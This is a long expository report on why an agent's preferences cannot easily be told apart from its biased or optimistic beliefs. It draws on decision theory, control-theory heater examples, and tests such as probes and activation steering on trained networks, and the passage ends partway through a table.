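Consider an agent that acts on a tilted distribution, as an agent with a biased generative model does. Let p(x) be its belief about an outcome x, and r(x) the reward it attaches to x. The tilted distribution is the belief multiplied by the exponential of the reward, which control as inference also uses, and rescaled to sum to 1:

p̃(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)) / Z

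Z is the sum of p(x) exp(r(x)) over all outcomes. An observer who knows p̃ exactly still can't recover p and r. She can pick any other belief p′ that gives every outcome some probability, and define

r′(x) = ln p̃(x) − ln p′(x)

Then p′(x) exp(r′(x)) equals p̃(x) for every x, so the new pair fits perfectly. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, and each has a matching reward.

Suppose the tilted probabilities are 0.9 for red and 0.1 for blue, or odds of 9 to 1. These odds equal the agent's believed odds multiplied by the exponential of the reward gap, which is the reward for red minus the reward for blue. An agent with beliefs of 0.5 and 0.5 and a gap of ln 9 (about 2.2) has these odds. So does an agent with beliefs of 0.75 and 0.25 and a gap of ln 3 (about 1.1), or one with beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1 and no preference. A belief of 0.99 in red also fits if the agent prefers blue by ln 11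 (about 2.4), so the observer can't tell which colour the agent would rather see.

If the agents act only on their tilted distributions, they all behave alike, even after they receive evidence about the lamp. A clue that is three times as likely if the lamp is blue divides the odds of red by three, whatever the agent believed before, so every agent's tilted odds of red fall from 9 to 3.

Decision theory has the same ambiguity in a different form. An agent that maximises expected utility multiplies each outcome's probability by its utility and adds up the products. A 0.5 chance of something worth 2 has an expected utility of 1, and so does a 0.8 chance of something worth 1.25. Someone who observes only how much the agent will give up for the chance learns the product, but not the probability or the utility.

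### Known odds and bets

The observer must fix either the belief or the preference independently to tell them apart. One way is to use a lottery with known odds. Suppose a fair coin now sets the lamp, and the agent accepts that red and blue are equally likely. Any remaining tilt towards red is then preference, because the agent's old belief no longer counts. The other way is to offer bets. If money is worth the same to the agent in a red room as in a blue one, the most it will pay, in pounds, for a ticket that yields £1 if the lamp is red equals its probability of red.

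The table gives the results for the four agents, assuming that each stores its belief and its reward separately and bets on its belief.

| Belief in red | Reward gap in favour of red | Tilted probability of red | Tilted probability once a coin sets the lamp | Highest price for the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.20 | 0.9 | 0.90 | £0.50 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.9 | 0.75 | £0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.50 | £0.90 |
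| 0.99 | −2.40 | 0.9 | 0.08 | £0.99 |

Either test would tell the four apart, but both can fail. An optimistic prior that resists evidence would stay at 0.9 after the experimenter introduced the coin, and she would mistake this for a strong preference for red. An agent that had only the tilted model would pay 90p for the ticket in every row. Bets also depend on money being worth the same to the agent whatever happens, and decision theorists have argued for decades about what to do when it isn't.

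### What Savage's theorem leaves open

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave the classic account of how choices reveal beliefs. In his framework, an act assigns a consequence to each state the world might be in. He proved that if a person's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, she chooses as though she were maximising expected utility. Her probabilities are then unique, and her utilities are unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

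Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, sets out a simple argument that the probabilities are not unique after all. Let f(s) be the consequence of act f in state s, and let q be any other distribution that gives every state some probability. Then

Σ p(s) u(f(s)) = Σ q(s) · [p(s)/q(s)] u(f(s))

Both sides give every act the same value, so they predict the same choices. On the right-hand side, the person's beliefs are q, and the utility of a consequence depends on the state in which she receives it. For example, suppose someone is indifferent between winning a prize if an event happens and winning it if the event doesn't happen. She may think the event is as likely to happen as not, or she may give it a probability of 1/3 and find the prize twice as valuable if it happens.

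Savage's probabilities are unique only if an outcome's utility is the same in every state. Edi Karni, an economist whom Baccelli quotes, calls this a convention that the axioms do not imply. Frank Ramsey's earlier method relied on an "ethically neutral" event, one that does not in itself matter to the person. Baccelli objects that this assumes the problem away.

*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) develops an example that Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and a decision theorist offers him bets to find out what he thinks of her chances. Suppose he puts them at 1/2, but money would be worth only half as much to him if she died. He would then value a ticket that pays if she lives twice as highly as one that pays the same if she dies. If the theorist assumed that money was worth the same to him either way,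 she would conclude that he puts his wife's chances at 2/3. His bets would not reveal the mistake, because they satisfy all of Savage's axioms.

In other cases the bets do show that something is wrong. Baccelli considers a husband who would become more cautious as a widower, so that the utility of £x would fall from x to √x. He gives his wife's death a probability of 0.5 and one kind of successful outcome a probability of 0.1. He would rather bet on the successful outcome when the prize is £100, since 0.1 × 100 is 10 and 0.5 × √100 is only 5. With a prize of £9 his preference reverses, because the values are now 0.9 and 1.5. His ranking of the two events therefore depends on the stakes, which breaks one of Savage's axioms. A husband who would regard money as a burden as a widower breaks a different axiom, because he would rather have a prize depend on an impossible event than on his wife's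 death.

A theorist might try to avoid the problem by using a prize that has the same value in every state, but it isn't always clear which prize that is. *State-Dependent Utilities* discusses an example with two currencies, where the states are different exchange rates. Suppose a franc buys one crown in state A and two crowns in state B, and a person is indifferent between winning ten crowns in A and ten crowns in B. If the theorist treats crowns as constant in value, her indifference implies that each state has a probability of 1/2. If the theorist treats francs as constant, it implies that B has a probability of 2/3, because ten crowns are worth ten francs in A but only five in B.

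### Fixing the utilities from outside

*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) proposed axioms for deriving probabilities and state-dependent utilities together. They require a person's actual preferences to be consistent with those she would have under a hypothetical probability distribution over the states. But the theorist chooses this distribution arbitrarily, and *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* points out that the resulting probabilities need not be unique. That paper develops another system, by Karni and Schmeidler, that makes them unique.

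*An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* presents a later version, which uses a second set of preferences over lotteries that specify both a state and a prize. The theorist could ask Mr Smith to imagine that a fair coin decides whether his wife lives, and to compare a lottery that pays £50 only if she lives with one that pays £100 only if she dies. If he is indifferent, money is worth half as much to him without her. The theorist can then divide his betting weights of 2/3 and 1/3 by 1 and 1/2. The results are equal, so his belief that she will live is 1/2.

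Nobody can offer him these lotteries, so the theorist has to rely on what he says he would choose. Baccelli concluded in 2015 that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond actual choices. The 2019 paper argues that some alternatives to expected utility are less exposed to the problem, but it doesn't present the problem as any less embarrassing for inferring beliefs from choices.

The economist Jacques Drèze suggested in 1961 that people's choices reveal their beliefs about an event when they can influence it. Suppose a person's bets fit beliefs of 0.5 and 0.5, and therefore also beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2 with rescaled utilities. She then takes a precaution that raises the probability of the first state from 0.5 to 0.6. If the rescaled utilities stay the same, the rescaled probabilities must change in proportion, from 0.8 to 0.96 and from 0.2 to 0.16. These add up to 1.12 instead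 of 1, so the rescaled account fails. A theorist can save it by assuming that the precaution also changes her utilities. *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) counts this kind of dependence on the act as another reason that infinitely many combinations of beliefs and utilities fit the same choices.

An agent's effort to bring about an outcome is weaker evidence of preference if the agent might work by active inference. In decision theory, someone who expects an outcome but doesn't care about it has no reason to make it more likely, so effort is evidence of preference. But an agent that acts to fulfil its predictions works for the outcome whether it prefers it or only expects it. An observer would have to know which theory describes the agent before she could interpret its effort.

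### Probabilities in the Jeffrey–Bolker theory

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, for which Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem, doesn't separate acts, states and consequences. It gives both a probability P and a desirability V to propositions, including propositions about what the agent will do. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If a certain truth has a desirability of 0, the same preferences also fit

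P′(X) = P(X)(1 + cV(X))

V′(X) = V(X) / (1 + cV(X))

for any constant c that keeps 1 + cV(X) positive. Suppose red and blue each have a probability of 0.5, with desirabilities of 1 and −1. With c = 0.5, the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25 and the desirabilities become 2/3 and −2. Both versions rank red above an even chance of either colour, and that chance above blue.

The formula for P′ is also a tilt, with 1 + cV(X) in place of the exponential. A positive c makes the agent more optimistic by raising the probability of whatever it likes. To compensate, good outcomes become less desirable and bad ones worse. Under Jeffrey's theory, we therefore can't always tell a realist from an optimist. The theory still allows less freedom than rescaling utilities state by state, and the probabilities become unique if desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit.

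### Inferring preferences from people who make mistakes

These theories all assume that agents choose well given their beliefs and desires. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. The planner contains all the person's biases, and false beliefs belong there too, since the paper counts them among the causes of irrational choice.

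Even if an observer knows the environment and the person's whole policy, so that further observation can't teach her anything, every possible reward function fits that policy. For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the same policy.

Scientists often deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation, and Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. For a controller that runs a heater below 20 °C, three very simple explanations are available:

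- The planner always runs the heater below 20 °C, whatever the reward, and the reward is zero.
- The planner maximises its immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing exactly what the controller does.
- The planner minimises its immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing exactly what the controller does.

Once the policy is written as a program, each of the three explanations takes only a few more lines. Every successful explanation contains the policy, because applying its planner to its reward produces the policy, so these three are about as short as an explanation can be. Reversing the sign of a reasonable reward, and having the planner reverse it back, also adds almost no length. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish someone who pursues health sensibly from someone who wants to be ill and always plans against her own wishes.

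The proof covers only programming languages that can express such operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that an explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than these three. They support this with examples such as anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay. A full account of a person would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

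Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of these, since they often agree about what others want and when others are making mistakes.

Methods that infer preferences and errors together rely on assumptions about how people make mistakes. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, a standard method assumes that people are noisily rational and choose actions by the softmax formula. This method gives wrong results when people repeat mistakes. If a woman keeps walking to a restaurant that closed last month, it might infer that she enjoys the walk. In 2015 Owain Evans and colleagues allowed for specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred them along with the preferences. This works if the researcher has included the right bias. A later method learns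 how people plan, but it needs supervised training and assumes that their planning is close to noisily rational.

If the restaurant puts up a sign and the woman stops coming, anyone who concludes that she had a false belief is assuming that signs change people's beliefs and not their tastes. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, note that methods for inferring rewards usually take the environment as given, and that none is meant to infer an agent's whole mental state from its policy alone.

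### When a physical system counts as having beliefs and goals

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) gives a formal condition under which an observer may describe a physical system as an agent with beliefs and a goal. The system is modelled as a machine with internal states, inputs and outputs. The observer must be able to assign each internal state a probability distribution over the hidden states of some imagined world. Whenever the machine receives an input, its new internal state must correspond to the distribution that Bayes' rule gives. Its outputs must also be the best actions for those beliefs and some reward function, which represents the goal.

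In one example, the internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which the observer reads as the probability that the hidden state is the first of two possible states. The machine changes its action when the number passes 0.1188. It never receives the rewards, which exist only in the observer's interpretation.

The beliefs must be consistent, but they don't have to be true. Biehl and Virgo contrast this with work on the free energy principle that derives a system's model from its actual surroundings. That approach leaves less room for ambiguity, because it can't attribute a belief in a world unlike the real one. It would rule out cases like the second heating controller, with its faulty records. Biehl and Virgo's own condition is demanding in other ways, since the observer has to know how the machine works inside and the machine has to follow Bayes' rule exactly.

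McGregor and colleagues use only behaviour, but assume the observer knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. They describe a goal as an event the system tries to make happen at least once. An interpretation pairs a goal with an environment the system supposedly believes it is in. They find that every system has at least one interpretation, although it may be trivial.

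In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that a policy is uniquely optimal under some interpretation exactly when it is deterministic. A random policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, so if it is optimal, they are equally good. For a deterministic policy, the observer can imagine an environment in which any departure from it destroys all chance of success. Under limits such as a lack of memory, however, a random policy can be uniquely optimal.

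One of their examples shows how a goal can look like a false belief. On its first step, a system succeeds with probability 0.9 and enters environment X, or fails and enters environment Y. It can't tell which it has entered. In X, action A would bring another success, while in Y, action B would bring the first. A system that wants to succeed at least once should choose B, because if it is in X it has already succeeded. An observer could credit it with this goal and the accurate belief that it is probably in X, or equally with the goal of succeeding now and the false belief that it is in Y.

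McGregor and colleagues call the updating rule behind the false belief "value-laden filtering". The system updates on what it senses and on the assumption that it has not yet succeeded, even if it has. They also show that the observer can redefine success as something that happens only once, and then attribute ordinary Bayesian updating to the same system.

### Whether there is a further fact

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we take a stance towards something, the "intentional stance", when we treat it as having beliefs and desires, and that doing so is worthwhile when it predicts behaviour well. McGregor and colleagues also regard such descriptions as optional. An interpretationist can therefore reply that if two descriptions agree about every choice a system would make in any circumstances, there may be no further fact about which is correct. The example of the two currencies makes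 this plausible, since it would be odd to insist that only crowns or only francs really keep their value.

The reply applies to fewer cases than it may seem to. The four lamp agents have the same tilted probabilities, but they would behave differently if a coin set the lamp, so there is a fact about which of them prefers red. Mr Smith is a harder case, because nobody can offer him the choices that would settle what he believes. If the interpretationist counts what he would choose if offered them, he has a definite belief after all. If she counts only choices someone could offer him, she has to say there is no fact about whether he puts his wife's chances at 1/2 or 2/3. That is hard to accept if his wife is relying on his opinion to decide whether to have the operation.

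The reply also doesn't make all descriptions equally good. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't rank interpretations. It even allows one in which the system believes it must do exactly what it does or lose all chance of success. They doubt that this would ever be a useful explanation, and suspect that limits on a system's resources could help to pick out better interpretations.

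The interpretationist has a strong case about the two heating controllers. With learning switched off, they respond identically to every reading, so she can say that "target" and "mistake" describe the engineers' reasons for choosing the numbers and nothing in the controllers. In systems that do more than store a number, different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Behavioural evidence can't show whether the difference between them matters, but examining the inside of a network might.

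## What a setpoint criterion detects in three controllers that behave alike

An engineer who can see and change a controller's parts still needs a rule for deciding which part is the goal. One such rule is the setpoint criterion, which counts a variable as a goal if the system acts to remove deviations from it. The two heating controllers considered so far had identical parts. Three heaters invented for this report have different parts but hold a room at the same temperature.

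### The same gap in three heaters

Each heater measures the temperature and works out a gap. It raises its power while the gap is positive and lowers it while the gap is negative, faster when the gap is larger. This is integral action, so the power reflects the sum of all past gaps.

Heater A has a setpoint of 21 °C and an accurate sensor. Heater B has a setpoint of 18 °C and a sensor that reads 3 degrees low. Heater C is an active-inference controller with an accurate sensor and a goal prior at 21 °C. Its prior and its sensor have equal variances, so its estimate lies halfway between the reading and 21, and its gap is the estimate minus the reading. If T is the true temperature, the gaps are

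A: 21 − T

B: 18 − (T − 3) = 21 − T

C: (T + 21)/2 − T = (21 − T)/2

The table gives the values when the room is at 16 °C.

| Heater | Stored number | Reading | Estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Setpoint, 21 | 16 | 16 | 5 |
| B | Setpoint, 18 | 13 | 13 | 5 |
| C | Goal prior, 21 | 16 | 18.5 | 2.5 |

B's low setpoint and low reading cancel out. C's gap is half the size of the others, which is only a difference in gain, the change in power per degree of gap. Doubling C's gain would make it match A and B.

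This assumes that C's estimate settles much faster than the room temperature does. Just after the temperature suddenly falls from 21 to 16, C's estimate is still 21 and its gap is 5, as in the other heaters. The gap then shrinks to 2.5 as the estimate settles.

The difference in gain affects how the room approaches its final temperature. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) gives a rule for choosing the integral gain from the system's response time. In a simple room, a heater tuned by this rule overshoots by about 4% when someone turns it up. If A and B follow the rule and C has the same gain setting, C takes longer and doesn't overshoot.

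All three heaters nevertheless settle at 21 °C. Åström and Murray prove that a controller with integral action can settle only when its gap is zero, because otherwise the sum keeps changing. The proof holds for any gain and doesn't require the room to respond in a simple way. If the heaters instead set their power in direct proportion to the gap, supplying 0.5 kW for each degree, they would settle at different temperatures. With 6 °C outside and a room that loses 0.1 kW for each degree of difference between inside and outside, A and B would settle at 18.5 °C and C at 16.7 °C.

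### Disturbing the room

The behavioural form of the setpoint criterion, called the Test for the Controlled Variable, is to disturb the room's temperature and see what temperature the heater restores. Powers (1995), in *Controlled versus controlling; a tutorial*, requires the disturbance to have at most a tenth of its predicted effect. The examiner must also check that the opposition comes from the system and stops when the system can no longer sense the quantity.

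In the same room and weather, holding 21 °C takes 1.5 kW. The examiner opens a window, which doubles the rate of heat loss. The temperature dips and then returns to 21 °C, with the heater now supplying 3 kW. At 1.5 kW, the room would have cooled to 13.5 °C. She closes the window, waits, and seals the sensor in an insulated box that keeps its reading constant. When she opens the window again, the power stays at 1.5 kW and the room cools to 13.5 °C. All three heaters give these results, so the behavioural form of the criterion assigns each a setpoint of 21 °C.

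The criterion correctly distinguishes the heaters from a plain radiator with a constant output of 1.5 kW. The radiator would also keep the room at 21 in this weather, but it would let the temperature fall to 13.5 when the window opened. Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, traces the idea to the psychologist William James, who compared Romeo on his way to Juliet with iron filings moving towards a magnet. A card stops the filings, but Romeo finds a way past a wall. The heaters are like Romeo in that they compensate for the disturbance, which the radiator does not do.

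Powers deliberately kept assumptions about internal organisation out of the test. He distinguishes the reference level, the value at which the system stops acting to change the quantity, from the reference signal, the internal quantity that sets this value. An observer can see the level but has to infer the signal. The level is 21 in both A and B, but the signal is 21 in A and 18 in B, and no disturbance of the room would reveal this difference.

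### Changing a number inside

In the internal form of the criterion, an examiner looks for a variable whose change moves the defended value. With access to the heaters' internals, the examiner makes one change at a time and waits for the room temperature to settle.

| Heater | Change | Defended temperature afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | Setpoint from 21 to 22 | 22 |
| B | Setpoint from 18 to 19 | 22 |
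| B | Sensor error from 3 to 4 degrees low | 22 |
| C | Goal prior from 21 to 22 | 22 |
| C | Estimate held at 22 | 22 |
| C | Variance of the goal prior doubled | 21 |

In B, both the setpoint and the sensor offset meet the criterion. The lecture notes for MIT's *Principles of Automatic Control* explain why the offset has such a large effect. They distinguish the error a control system measures from the actual error, and show that a loop's sensitivity to disturbances and its sensitivity to sensor errors always add up to 1. Integral action eliminates the effect of a steady disturbance, so a steady sensor error shifts the output by its full amount. In the proportional heater, which doesn't fully correct disturbances, a sensor error of 3 degrees would shift the room temperature by only 2.5 degrees.

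The same is true of A and C. If A's sensor began to read a degree low, A would hold the room at 22. A's sensor offset is easy to overlook only because it is zero. In Marken's model of a control system, an input function always comes between the controlled quantity and the comparator, so the defended state corresponds to the reference signal but need not equal it. The difference between them need not be a fixed number of degrees. If B's sensor instead showed six-sevenths of the true temperature, a setpoint of 18 would still hold the room at 21, but a setpoint of 19 would hold it at about 22.2.

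When the examiner holds C's estimate at 22, the heater raises the reading to 22 and keeps it there, so the internal form of the criterion picks out C's state estimate as well as its goal prior. If she holds A's estimate at 22, the gap stays at −1 and the heater's output falls to zero, so A's estimate fails the criterion.

The criterion rules out some parts, such as the variance of C's prior, which affects how fast the room recovers but not where it settles. It also correctly identifies the defended outcome in every case. However, it doesn't determine which of the remaining parts is the goal. In B it picks out both the setpoint and the sensor offset, though most people would call the setpoint what B aims for and the offset a mistake about the room.

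### When the defended temperature is enough

Defenders of the criterion can reply that the outcome is what matters. Someone who knows that a heater defends 21 °C can predict its power in any weather without knowing whether it is A, B or C. For example, the power will be 2.5 kW when it is −4 °C outside and 0.6 kW when it is 15 °C. For a parent worried about an overheated nursery, none of the three heaters is safer than the others.

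Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, applies similar reasoning to animal experiments. An animal gets one food pellet for every n presses of a lever. If it acts to keep its rate of food constant, a single observation of that rate predicts its behaviour on many other schedules. An animal that defends 2 pellets a minute should press 20 times a minute when a pellet takes 10 presses, and 60 times when a pellet takes 30. If the experimenter adds a free pellet every minute, the 60 presses should drop to 30, and with 2 free pellets a minute they should stop. Powers reports that animals press faster when each pellet takes more presses, and stop when free food reaches the defended rate. The predictions are the same whether the animal wants 2 pellets a minute or expects them.

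He also grants that some mistakes about a system's internal workings are harmless. Engineers who study pilots often diagram the comparison between actual and desired instrument readings as happening outside the pilot, although he thinks it happens inside. He writes that these few mislabelings have no practical consequences if the purpose is only to keep aeroplanes from hitting the ground, but he calls them a red herring for anyone interested in the properties of people.

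### Recalibrating B's sensor

The defenders' predictions hold only while the parts of the heater stay the same. Suppose a technician replaces B's sensor with an accurate one. With the room at 21, the new sensor reads 21 and the gap is 18 − 21 = −3, so B turns itself down until the room reaches 18, and its power falls from 1.5 kW to 1.2 kW. Putting a new accurate sensor in A or C changes nothing. A forecast based on the defended temperature would have been right about A and C but 3 degrees wrong about B.

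The change need not be sudden. If B's old sensor had drifted by another half a degree, the room would have risen to 21.5 although nobody had touched the setpoint. B could not have corrected this without accurate information about the temperature from outside the loop. Chandrasekar and Bernstein (2007), in *Setpoint tracking with actuator offset and sensor bias*, report that the usual layout of controllers cannot bring a system with one input and one output to its setpoint if its sensor is biased and its actuator has an offset. A steady draught acts on the room much like an offset in the heater's power.

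The difference also matters when another device uses the heater's estimate. Suppose each heater has an alarm that sounds when its estimate is below 17 °C. If an open window cools the room to 16, A's alarm sounds, but C's doesn't because its estimate is 18.5. B's alarm sounds whenever the room is below 20. All three heaters regulate the room to 21, but only A's alarm works as intended.

Whether the new sensor helps depends on why B's setpoint was 18. Powers describes a helmsman who keeps the compass several degrees east of the intended course because he remembers that magnetic north lies west of true north. B's owner may have made a similar correction. If she wanted 21 and knew that the sensor read 3 degrees low, she would have set the dial to 18, and after the repair she would turn it up to 21. If she wanted 18 and didn't know about the fault, the repair gives her the right temperature for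 the first time. The heater has the same setpoint in both cases, so an examiner can find the setpoint and still not know what temperature the owner wants, because the heater doesn't store that.

### Requiring an accurate estimate

A stricter criterion could count a variable as a goal only if the controller also has an accurate estimate of the quantity the goal concerns. This fits the objection from the hand and the mug, where a person knows where her hand is and wants it somewhere else.

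Controller A passes because its estimate equals the true temperature, and B fails because its estimate is always 3 degrees low. Failing B seems wrong, since its setpoint is as clearly a target as A's, just as someone whose watch is slow still wants to catch her train.

A looser version would require only that the estimate follow the room's temperature. B would then pass, because its estimate falls by a degree whenever the room cools by a degree. C's estimate falls by half a degree, so the examiner would have to decide how large a change is enough.

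C fails the strict version of the criterion, but only while the room is away from 21. Once the room settles, C's estimate is correct, so an examiner who checked only settled heaters would accept C and reject B. To see that C fails, she has to check its estimate during a disturbance.

When the optimistic prior is very precise, the result depends on which signal is labelled the estimate. Suppose C's prior is a thousand times as precise as its sensor. In a room at 16 °C, its estimate is 20.995, so it fails the criterion badly. But it has the same working parts as A, namely a nearly constant signal of 21, an accurate reading of 16, and an integrator that sums the difference. The simulated car whose speed estimate always equalled its target had reached the same limit. An engineer who calls the reading the estimate would conclude that this version of C meets the criterion, while an active-inference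 theorist who calls the constant signal the estimate would conclude that it doesn't.

A heater could also avoid the argument about labels by keeping an accurate estimate for its display and using a separate prediction of 21, which resists correction, to drive its power. This heater would pass, so the requirement doesn't rule out a precise optimistic prior.

### Requiring two distinguishable inputs

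Another amendment requires the controller to compute the gap between the wanted value and the present value with a comparator. The examiner must be able to vary the comparator's two inputs separately.

A passes with 21 and its reading as the inputs, and B passes with 18 and its reading. This amendment also resolves the ambiguity in B. The sensor offset alters the reading before the comparison but is not itself an input to the comparator, so the examiner can identify 18 as the reference, which neither form of the original criterion allowed her to do.

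The amendment depends on where the examiner draws the boundary of the controller. Åström and Murray show a common design in which the reference and the measurement are subtracted outside the controller, so its only input is the error. An examiner who looked only inside that controller would find no reference, even though the complete loop has one. In their alternative design, the controller receives the reference and the measurement separately. Its integral part uses the difference, while its other parts respond only to the measurement. If the examiner raises both the reference and the measurement by a degree, the single-input design doesn't react, but the two-input design changes its power briefly, until the integral part compensates.

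Controller C fails the criterion when its variances are equal. Its power depends on the difference between its estimate and its reading, but the reading makes up half of the estimate. If the reading rises by 2 degrees, the estimate rises by 1, so the examiner can't vary one without the other. Baioumy and colleagues remark that classical controllers are not usually given both a goal-biased belief and the raw measurements.

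The amendment rejects C when its prior is moderately strong, but a precise enough optimistic prior defeats it as well. When the prior is a thousand times as precise as the sensor, the estimate hardly moves with the reading, so the comparator effectively has two separate inputs and the amendment admits C.

### Requiring that the variable ignore present evidence

The remaining amendment comes from direction of fit. A variable counts as a goal only if changing it shifts the value the controller defends and it doesn't change in response to evidence about the present.

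The amendment rules out C's estimate, which follows the reading, but not its goal prior. The setpoints in A and B also pass. B's sensor offset passes too, because it doesn't respond to the room's temperature, so B again has two candidates. The amendment therefore doesn't separate the setpoints in A and B from the prior in C.

Requiring a setpoint to ignore all evidence is also too strict for some goals. Stephan and colleagues describe how the body may temporarily change its setpoints for blood pressure and stress hormones when it has to fight or flee, to protect more important setpoints. These changes respond to evidence about a present threat, but the new blood pressure is still a target while the threat lasts. The criterion could instead require only that a setpoint ignore evidence about the quantity it regulates, and the blood pressure target would then qualify.

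This amendment does not exclude a precise optimistic prior, since resistance to evidence is part of what makes a prior optimistic in this sense. The original test was never meant to exclude such cases. In his tutorial, Powers uses the single term "reference signal" for goal, purpose, intention, desire and expectation.

| Requirement | A | B | C, equal variances | C, very precise prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
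| Accurate estimate | Admitted | Rejected | Rejected during a disturbance | Depends on which signal counts as the estimate |
| Comparator with two distinguishable inputs | Admitted | Admitted, with 18 as the reference | Rejected | Admitted |
| Variable ignores present evidence | Admitted | Admitted, but so is the sensor offset | Admitted | Admitted |

Applying all three requirements would reject B, which has a goal and a faulty sensor. Dropping the accuracy requirement would admit B, but it would also admit the version of C with the very precise prior.

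The unbiased controller that Baioumy and colleagues built for robot arms keeps its estimate separate from its target, so a heater adapted from the basic version would meet every requirement of the setpoint criterion. An engineer could replace the target with a mistaken forecast that the room is usually at 21, and the heater would still meet every requirement and hold the room at 21.

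## Tests that separate preferences from optimistic beliefs in trained networks

A heater can store its target separately from its temperature estimate even if the target began as someone's mistaken forecast. Measuring the heater can't reveal that origin, but an examiner can see how the stored numbers respond when she changes something other than the room temperature. Goals and biased beliefs often respond differently to such changes, and four tests use this difference.

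The three heaters that all hold a room at 21 °C are good test cases because it is easy to work out what each should do. Heater A has a setpoint of 21 °C and an accurate sensor. Heater B has a setpoint of 18 °C and a sensor that reads 3 degrees low. Heater C has a goal prior that pulls its temperature estimate halfway to 21 °C.

### Reading and changing a network's activations

A trained neural network has no labelled parts. It turns an input into an output through a series of layers, and the numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. Researchers commonly use three tools to work with activations.

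A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, plus a constant, fitted to predict a quantity such as room temperature. If it predicts well in new cases, the activations contain information about the temperature. Activation patching tests whether the network uses that information. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and sees whether the output changes. Steering means adding the same set of numbers to a layer's activations throughout a run, for example to raise the temperature that the probe predicts.

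Steering can distinguish heaters A and B from heater C. If an examiner adds one degree to each heater's estimate, the room with heater A cools to 20, because A compares its setpoint of 21 with an estimate that is a degree too high. The same happens with B. With C, the room warms to 23, because C's power depends on how far its estimate lies above its reading. Similarly, if steering a network towards "the room is warm" makes it turn the heating down, the network is using that signal as an estimate of the present. If it turns the heating up, the signal works like a goal or an optimistic belief.

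### Blocking the action

In the first test, the examiner disconnects the heating elements and holds the room at 18 °C. A estimates 18, B 15 and C 19.5. One reading is not enough, because a sensor that reads high could also produce C's overestimate. At 24 °C, the estimates are 24, 21 and 22.5. B is again 3 degrees too low, but C has gone from 1.5 degrees too high to 1.5 degrees too low. A straight line through C's two estimates matches the true temperature at 21 °C, so the examiner can find the target without seeing the heater reach it.

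Baioumy and colleagues ran a version of this test when an obstacle stopped their robot arm. They had built the controller, so they could read its estimate directly. In a trained network, a researcher has to find the estimate with a probe, and the obvious way to fit the probe invalidates the test.

Suppose she fits the probe to the true temperature. B's estimate is always 3 degrees low, so the probe learns to add 3. C's estimate is half the temperature plus 10.5, so the probe learns to double it and subtract 21. In the room at 18 °C, the probe's output is 18 for all three heaters. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a probe's labels bring in information from outside the model, which makes it hard to interpret the probe's output as the model's own belief.

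She can solve this problem in C by changing the goal after fitting the probe. If she moves the goal prior from 21 to 25, C's estimate in the same room rises from 19.5 to 21.5. The probe still doubles the estimate and subtracts 21, so its report rises from 18 to 22. Moving A's or B's setpoint doesn't change the probe's report. This test reveals C's bias, but B's needs a different one.

A negative result shows only that any pull of the goal on the estimate is small. If C trusted its sensor a hundred times as much as its prior, its estimate in the room at 18 °C would be 18.03, and ordinary noise would hide the difference. A network may also detect that its commands have stopped working and treat the situation as a fault, and then the researcher learns little about its normal estimate.

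### Supplying good evidence about the present

The examiner then reconnects the heating, puts an accurate thermometer beside each heater, and lets the heater learn its own sensor's error. As when a technician replaces the sensors, A and C still defend 21 °C, while the temperature that B defends falls towards 18 °C. C may also use the thermometer to improve its estimate. If the thermometer has a tenth of the variance of C's own sensor, C's estimate in a room at 18 °C falls from 19.5 °C to 18.25 °C, but its target does not change.

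How fast this happens depends on how strongly B trusted its sensor. Suppose B initially believes that the sensor's error is zero and gives that belief the weight of ten comparisons with the thermometer. After ten comparisons B defends 19.5 °C, and after ninety it defends 18.3 °C. If the initial belief has the weight of 10,000 comparisons, ninety comparisons lower the defended temperature only to 20.97 °C, and B looks just like A. A researcher should therefore check that equally strong evidence changes some other belief in the network before counting resistance as a sign of a goal.

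Goals can also change, as in the homeostatic agents Kandemir and Çelikok mention, whose setpoints adapt to their history. A change in the temperature an agent tries to maintain therefore doesn't prove that the stored number was a belief.

A network can receive evidence in its input or through further training. Evidence in the input does not change the weights, so it may fail to shift a false belief that the network acquired in training, and the belief then resembles a goal. Further training can change the belief but may also change the network's goals. A language model may also treat a sentence such as "this room is normally at 18" as a request to keep the room at 18. Patching can help locate the belief. The researcher copies activations from a run with the evidence into a run without it. If the second run now settles at the corrected temperature, those activations carry the belief.

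### Giving the estimate a second job

The errors of B and C can affect another device, as with the alarm that sounds when a heater's estimate is below 17 °C. Suppose someone also connects a window that should open when the estimate is above 24 °C. The table gives the true room temperatures at which the alarm and window respond.

| Device | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
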